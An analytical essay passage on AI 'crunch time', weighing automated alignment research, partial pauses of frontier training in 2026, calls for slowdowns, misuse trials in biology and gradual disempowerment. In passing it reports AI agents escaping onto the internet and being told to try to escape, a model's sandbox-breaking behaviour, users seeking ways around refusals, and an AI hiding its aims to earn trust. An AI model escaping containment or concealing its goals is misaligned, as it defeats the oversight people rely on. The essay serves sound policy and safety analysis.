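Critics say the plan doesn't explain how the AI doing the safety work would itself be aligned. Connor Leahy and colleagues, in a 2024 passage that Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use it to work on alignment. "Somewhere along the story, alignment gets implicitly solved", they write. This is a fair criticism of any version of the plan that jumps from a fairly safe first system to AI solving alignment.

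The best reply is that people could start by aligning an AI researcher about as good as the top human experts, instead of a superintelligence. Carlsmith proposes this, and it matches Leike's minimal viable product. It can't be harder than the whole problem, since anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned human-level AI researcher. It may be much easier, and the AI researcher would then speed up the rest of the work.

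He also sorts the research by how well people can check it. Some of it only involves improving a number. A lot of the rest is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is the hardest to check, because people can do little except think about an argument, and experts disagree. He would automate the experimental work first, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work, for example by studying how training generalises and how to catch a schemer.

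This replaces the missing step with several smaller ones, but the evidence from 2026 covers only the easiest of them. Anthropic's agents could improve a numerical score, but those studied by Kirgis and colleagues couldn't yet do good experimental science on open questions. AI has to be able to do that before it can help much with the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues would add that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as how to interpret what a model did, and that these affect the larger ones.

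In the end, somebody also has to trust an AI in a situation that nobody could safely test. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that such trust can be reasonable, since he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him even though the friend has never had the chance. But he says his own picture of how to control an AI's motives is "certainly not a 'solution'". People have much less experience with AI than with friends, and an AI hiding its aims would also try to earn that trust.

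The objection therefore defeats any claim that AI labour can replace a method for making AI trustworthy, though it doesn't prove that the plan must fail. Carlsmith accepts that people might run out of time or invest too little even if every step was possible, and says he has no "fancy responses" to those problems. If the plan didn't work at all, the two main alternatives he sees are not building superintelligence and making human researchers much more capable, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Research on human enhancement would probably take a long time, so it would need a much longer pause, which he doesn't expect to be easy to arrange.

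## Could crunch time be slowed down?

In 2026 AI companies showed that they could stop some of their work for days or weeks. People worried about crunch time usually want AI research slowed by years, and nobody has yet come close to that. A company can slow down alone only while its lead lasts, and in 2026 leads were months long. A longer slowdown would need companies to agree on one, a government to require it, or the United States and China to make a deal.

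### Slowing by degrees

A pause can be partial. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that companies would by default put nearly 100% of their AI labour into making better AI, that a full pause would cut this to 0%, and that they could choose anything in between. They would move the rest into protective work such as alignment and biodefence. Stretching one year into ten, as she wanted, could involve many small pauses. She might let capabilities rise a little further first, if companies could steer the gains towards protective skills while the systems were still controllable.

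Moving AI labour away from research slows it less than proportionally, because the chips that run experiments keep working. Under the rough formula from Greenblatt that Kwa used, cutting the labour by 90% would make the same progress take only about 3.5 times as long. To make it take ten times as long, a company would have to move more than 98% of the labour, or 90% of both the labour and the computing power for experiments. The formula leaves out the feedback loop in which research improves AI labour, so the company would have to keep moving more of it to maintain the slowdown.

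Greenblatt proposes holding everyone's AI systems at about the level of the best human experts for perhaps five years or more, while Cotra would rather let capabilities rise slowly. If most problems show up only in more capable systems, people would learn less from five years at one level than from a gradual increase. But if every increase carries a real chance of losing control, it is safer to get as much safety work as possible out of the systems people can still manage.

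Cotra also noticed that people who favor opposite policies may want similar speeds. Those who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. Those who want to slow it down expect everything to happen in a year or so, and would like it to take ten. Better evidence about the default pace might therefore resolve more of this disagreement than a debate about values.

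### What each kind of slowdown needs

A company can slow down alone without anyone's agreement, but it needs a lead that it is willing to give up. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of China. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, he said in October that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Holding back a release loses sales, but it doesn't slow research if the company's own staff keep using the model.

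Companies that agree to slow down together have to trust one another or check that the others are complying. They may also need an exception from competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wanted common standards partly so that careful companies wouldn't lose out, and said that a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same.

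OpenAI suggested measuring the limits with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, combined with other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits, so for now it would depend almost entirely on trust.

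A law would avoid the competition problem, because companies would be following a common rule instead of making a private agreement, and inspections would largely replace the trust that such an agreement needs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for such a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The authorities could also block training or deployment if safety hadn't kept up with ability.

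Any such law would have to get past President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counted the votes after the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thought this would be hard but expected narrower measures to do better, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

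An international deal would have to bind governments that distrust each other, so each would want to know how many chips the others had and what they were using them for. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a clash over this in November. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state".

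Hodak's objection is weakest at the start of a pause, when only huge data centres can train a frontier model and inspectors could watch them. It gets stronger over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. If that amount halved every nine months, as Epoch AI found for image recognition, a training run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 1,000 after five years. Stopping research on methods would slow this decline, but inspectors would find a research ban much harder to check than the use of large data centres.

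### What companies stopped in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

The first real pauses followed the summer's break-ins. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training at about the same time, as it explained in *Improving our alignment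 and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September after another agent reached the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access and fixing the flaws its own agents had found when told to try to escape. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

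Anthropic's delay in November was different because, by its own account, no incident had prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model so it could first improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and similar work, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied in January.

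| Pause | What stopped | How long | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned frontier run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic stopped some riskier training at about the same time |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | OpenAI had a pause of its own |
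| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the third day |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | OpenAI and Google brought out new models |

The last column shows little sign that one company's pause led others to slow down, although releases are a poor guide to this because companies train models well before they sell them. Anthropic itself kept releasing models, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models from OpenAI and Google within ten days of that release. Outsiders couldn't see anyone's training schedule, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the delay. But Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its October share filing, where a false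 statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something.

We can't learn much from these pauses about what companies would do if stopping hurt them more. OpenAI was repairing security holes, and carrying on would have risked another break-in. A company can also restart once repairs are done, whereas one that stopped because it didn't understand its model's aims might not know when to restart. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it gave no figure.

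Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, since its rivals were close behind and nothing had forced it to stop. But Anthropic may have given up little. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model understated this a little. Investors didn't seem to mind either. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement, although index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway. Delaying would be much harder in crunch time, because a company would lose more progress with each week of delay and a close rival might be about to automate its research. Anthropic's February policy allows it not to pause in that situation.

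### The calls for a longer slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked more for the means to slow down than for a slowdown itself. They described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment published alongside the statement, Shengjia Zhao warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

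In September Amodei called for an extra year or two. By his own figures, two years is at least twice America's usual lead over China, so it would be hard for America to do this alone. He hoped to widen the lead with export controls while the two countries talked. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, but talks about incidents are far from an agreement on the pace of AI development. Four days later the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

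The demands grew after METR's November estimate. Mowshowitz reported that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape, and that the AI Futures Project's ideal was an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told developers to stop. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), he argued that people could still get many of AI's benefits from specialised systems such as AlphaFold and from spreading existing technology.

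Amodei rejected a pause on 30 November as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, partly to show China that America is serious, and then a hard push to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

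Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals for a law, including risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with exemptions for safety and security work. Lifland modeled the longer wait under the generous assumption that it applies to every improvement from January 2027. In the model, the wait delays a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The first delay is roughly one waiting period and the second is up to two, because each generation of models has its own.

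The waiting period would help, but it would extend Cotra's twelve months to perhaps fourteen, and she wanted ten years. Lifland would lengthen the wait and cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check than the waiting period, which requires someone to decide whether a given project counts as safety work, a decision that Anthropic makes for its own projects.

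### What could go wrong

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. This is a strong argument against one company stopping for a year, but a much weaker one against a short pause or a rule that binds everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But that lead is 6–12 months at most, so anyone who thinks the precautions need five years has to rely on China agreeing to slow down too.

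Computing power would also accumulate during a pause. If the world's AI chips kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, a company that resumed large training runs after two years could have around 11 times as much computing power, and after five years nearly 400 times. Its first new model might then be a far bigger jump than any that people had practised on. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, but they would still want some for running existing models. Any multi-year stop would therefore need limits on how fast training could grow afterwards, which is one reason to prefer Cotra's gradual climb. Research ideas would accumulate too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted the research Anthropic continued would make up some of the lost time.

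Bowman warned that a long stop could also damage credibility if the acceleration that people forecast in November never came. Some people are already tired of the warnings, and the Tech Trenches post complained that AI companies had been saying the same thing since 2019. Even a pause that worked could look like a mistake, because nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. Smaller steps would do less damage to credibility if they proved unnecessary, but a company could also abandon them more quietly.

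## Is the risk concentrated in one period at all?

Slowing crunch time down, or saving effort for it, makes most sense if much of the total risk from AI falls within it. People who doubt that it does argue that criminals or states may use AI to cause a catastrophe sooner, that people may lose their influence gradually without any takeover, that AI may spread too slowly for there to be a crunch, or that later periods may be just as dangerous. The evidence on early misuse is the most concrete, and so far it suggests that AI gives amateurs only modest help in a laboratory. The other three arguments depend mostly on reasoning about the future.

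### Misuse before crunch time

Someone who wants to kill many people needs only an AI that helps with the steps he can't manage, not one that can do research by itself. According to a METR (2026) note, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The note's author then worked with the research group Active Site to test whether beginners could use such knowledge to get results in a real laboratory.

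In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the best models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods.

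Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

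Only nine participants finished, which is too few to prove much. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what a beginner could do, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

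One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They compared participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with asking for the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%.

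Much of the failure therefore came at a stage that people could complete entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes involved and handle badly worded questions much better, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

AI helped beginners much more in a study of tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate there as novices with only the internet. But that study used models of the same generation as the laboratory trial, so it doesn't show how much newer models help, and there is less evidence about those. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3, another company's model, helped novices write plans for making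 a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. A small trial with one extreme result can't really establish that, and a written plan doesn't show what someone could do in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The September review suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian,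 Anthropic described five cases of potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, all involving researchers. Some of them looked for ways around the restrictions after the system refused. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments, so the cases don't prove that anyone intended harm. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, said that AI amplifies the expertise such users already have.

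In computer security, AI models are good enough to be dangerous. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test. Anthropic blocks high-risk security tasks in Fable, the widely available version, and lets organisations apply for access to the fuller version. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Giving defenders access first can therefore reduce the danger, if they can install the fixes.

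Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found that AI help had a fivefold effect for amateurs, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is normally 2% a year and AI doubles it for the five years before crunch time, adding ten percentage points in total. If one in ten of these outbreaks became a global catastrophe, misuse would add about one point of catastrophic risk, a tenth of the risk in the crunch year alone in the earlier hazard example.

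People who expect crunch time can accept all of this. Cotra already lists protective equipment among the things to build early. Their main reply is that humanity would probably recover from even a terrible attack, while a successful AI takeover would be permanent. They can add that an AI's usefulness to attackers rises with its general ability, so misuse should also get worse as crunch time approaches. But attackers don't need the best model. Once a dangerous enough one is free to download, nobody can withdraw it, and the danger lasts until the defences improve.

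### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize power and every AI did what its users asked.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work about 60%.
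2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more work. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over.
3. Income stops flowing mainly to workers. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and governments have less reason to educate them or listen to them.
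4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, for example, to win support for still more automation.
5. Eventually people can't steer any of these systems, and may struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses can put to more profitable use.

Countries that live on oil revenue show how this might work in government. Their rulers don't depend much on taxes from citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or let an uprising succeed. An automated security force would remove that check and could be very good at predicting protests and stopping them early.

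Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going with few human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small and fairly harmless early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted so much about it online that the posts ended up in later models' training data, and even other companies' models can easily fall into the role.

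A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this remedy could backfire. It would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them for money. Rising living standards wouldn't be much reassurance either. In the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages grow at first because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse before AI has automated everything.

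In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, the usual picture of an abrupt catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI, from "accumulative" risk. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. For example, fake news could destroy trust in officials, automation could put millions out of work, and cyberattacks could damage the power grid. A pandemic or a financial crisis might then cause the collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that these ordinary social harms could lead to human extinction, though many people treat the two as separate subjects.

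In Kasirzadeh's account, people would see the damage pile up. But in the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy could boom while human influence shrank, and there might never be a crisis that made people act.

Neither account identifies a single AI or a single moment to watch for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the management of such risks would have to happen outside the AI companies, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Wars, recessions or a political backlash could interrupt it, and people who were losing their jobs would still be able to vote for some time.

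Cotra's view of the timetable suggests a different reply. The second step needs AI that can do nearly everything people can do, which crunch time is supposed to produce. Until then, firms still need staff, and staff can bargain. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that weaker systems will probably have changed a good deal of the world by the time AI beats the best experts at computer work, but that she expects change to be much faster from then on. On this view, most of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come during or after crunch time, and people who came through it with trustworthy AI would have very capable help in resisting that loss.

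This answer is more convincing about the timing of the risk than about how to prevent it. A trustworthy AI does what its owner wants, and many owners would profit from replacing people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual systems aren't sufficient, and that no one has a concrete plan for preventing gradual human disempowerment.

Their argument also raises a problem for Greenblatt's idea of holding AI at about the level of the best human experts for five years or more. That would give people time to study dangerous systems before building more dangerous ones. But AI at that level could do most office work, so employers might spend those years replacing staff with it.

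### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a crunch at all. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing a new method from building products with it, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who swapped steam engines for electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories to take advantage of electricity, which took decades. Regulation and fear of accidents slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. If AI is similar, its harms will show up gradually in particular uses, and people will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can develop powerful AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power.

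In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested that this argument never gets settled because each side has a built-in explanation of why the other is wrong. People who expect slow change say that others have wrongly predicted such revolutions before, and that stories about fast progress always leave out the snags. So they can doubt a story even when they see no flaw in it. People who expect fast change think sceptics assume bottlenecks without examining them. When they examine one themselves, they find that it might keep growth below 1,000% a year, but they see no reason it would keep growth to 2%, or even 10%.

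The events of 2026 could support both sides. Mother Jones noted that AI's effects can be harder to see in real-world data than in simulated tests, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because Hugging Face hadn't adopted OpenAI's agents or had any chance to set rules for them.

The main weakness of the slow-adoption argument against crunch time is that adoption is slow mostly outside AI companies. A company that automates its own research doesn't need customers, a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Hospitals could take 20 years to trust AI without slowing that research. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has its own bottlenecks, such as the computing power for experiments. They might be right, but that is a claim about how fast research can go, and the history of electric motors is weak evidence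 for it.

Later in 2025 they and three members of the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, wrote down what they agreed on. Both sides thought that a very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future, that alignment was unsolved, and that governments should look out for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree, mostly about whether such systems are coming soon, so better measurements from inside the companies ought to interest both sides.

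### Dangers that come later

The software feedback loop may not be the last dangerous one. Cotra expects AI and robots to take over the physical work of making chips and machines soon afterwards, and she thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. A company or country whose robots multiplied fastest could produce more than all its rivals combined, including weapons, which would be dangerous even if the robots did exactly what their owners wanted.

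Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as one of several problems that a burst of technological progress would bring. Others include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups seizing power, the treatment of AI systems that might have moral standing, and rules for claiming resources in space. It argues that people can't leave all of these problems to a future superintelligence, because some will arrive before it does and some chances to act will have passed by then.

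Aligned AI could make it easier to seize power. A dictator would still need human soldiers if AI soldiers were unreliable, but might not need many people if they were obedient. Obedient AI could also make bad decisions last. A government could build its present beliefs into the systems that run its courts, schools and army, and those systems wouldn't grow old or give way to a generation with different ideas.

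Readers complained that Bowman's *Checklist* (2024) had little to offer here. One pointed out that Bowman defined alignment narrowly, as developers being able to steer their systems with confidence, and asked why anyone should expect them to steer well. Power or clever persuasion might corrupt them, or they might not have been benevolent to begin with. They might also make a philosophical mistake, such as being wrong about what makes a life go well, and AI would carry it out on a vast scale. The reader found only one mention of wisdom in the plan and nothing about how to get it.

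Another reader cared about a plan for AI that follows instructions only as part of a plan for AI that does good things. This reader thought power corrupts partly because people who have it feel they no longer need a plan for using it well.

Bowman was writing about what an AI developer should do, and he wanted outside institutions or broad agreement to settle the larger questions. That is sensible, since an AI company shouldn't decide them alone. A believer in crunch time can also argue that the order matters, because people won't get to make any of the later decisions if a misaligned AI takes over, but can use AI to think about them if they keep control. Cotra already counts moral philosophy among the skills she would like AI to help develop.

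The order doesn't help with hurried decisions, though. If crunch time lasts a year, a president or chief executive may have to decide within months who commands the new systems, probably before anyone trusts AI advice on ethics or politics. They could try to avoid permanent commitments until there is time to think. But a leader who sees a chance to get permanently ahead of a rival has a strong reason not to wait, and postponing the decision would require an agreement between the two.

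### Where the effort would go

Acting on each argument would move money and staff to different work. Some of that work would be useful even if crunch time came when expected.

| Argument | What would get more effort | Its value if crunch time comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse AI first | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, vetted access to dangerous skills, masks, quicker software fixes | High, since a hostile AI could use the same weapons |
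| People lose influence gradually | Tracking which decisions AI makes, and incomes and rights that don't depend on having a job | Moderate, since a fast transition could outrun new laws |
| AI spreads slowly | Safety rules for each industry, accident reports, studies of AI in real work | Low inside AI companies, unless the reports cover internal use |
| Later periods are also dangerous | Limits on who can command AI-run armies and factories, and rules against permanent decisions | High if people stay in control, none if they don't |

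Governments have made the most visible start on misuse. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard is enough. RAND recommends restricting access, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks. The host of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND podcast about that strategy, noted that AI models had already designed entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. Homeland Security Newswire listed a report that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

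Work on gradual disempowerment could start with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Most of this work needs statisticians more than AI researchers, so it would take little away from preparing for crunch time.

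Many of these views are compatible. Someone can worry about biological attacks now and still think that the chance of a takeover peaks around human research ability. Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for both. Someone can also accept Cotra's timetable and believe that most of the risk lies in the decade afterwards, because a short period can have the highest risk per year and still account for less than half of the total. That person should prepare for crunch time but shouldn't assume that surviving it ends the problem.

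Narayanan and Kapoor's view also fits easily with concern about misuse, since organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be slow to adopt defences against it. It is harder to reconcile with gradual disempowerment. Both views describe gradual change, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in nearly every role, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and do more of the work of directing AI.

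Other combinations of views don't fit together. A person can't consistently expect an intelligence explosion within two years and also rely on slow adoption to give society time to adjust. A funder who thinks misuse is already a serious danger can't justify holding almost all their money in reserve for crunch time, unless AI labour will become so cheap and useful that waiting saves more lives than acting now.
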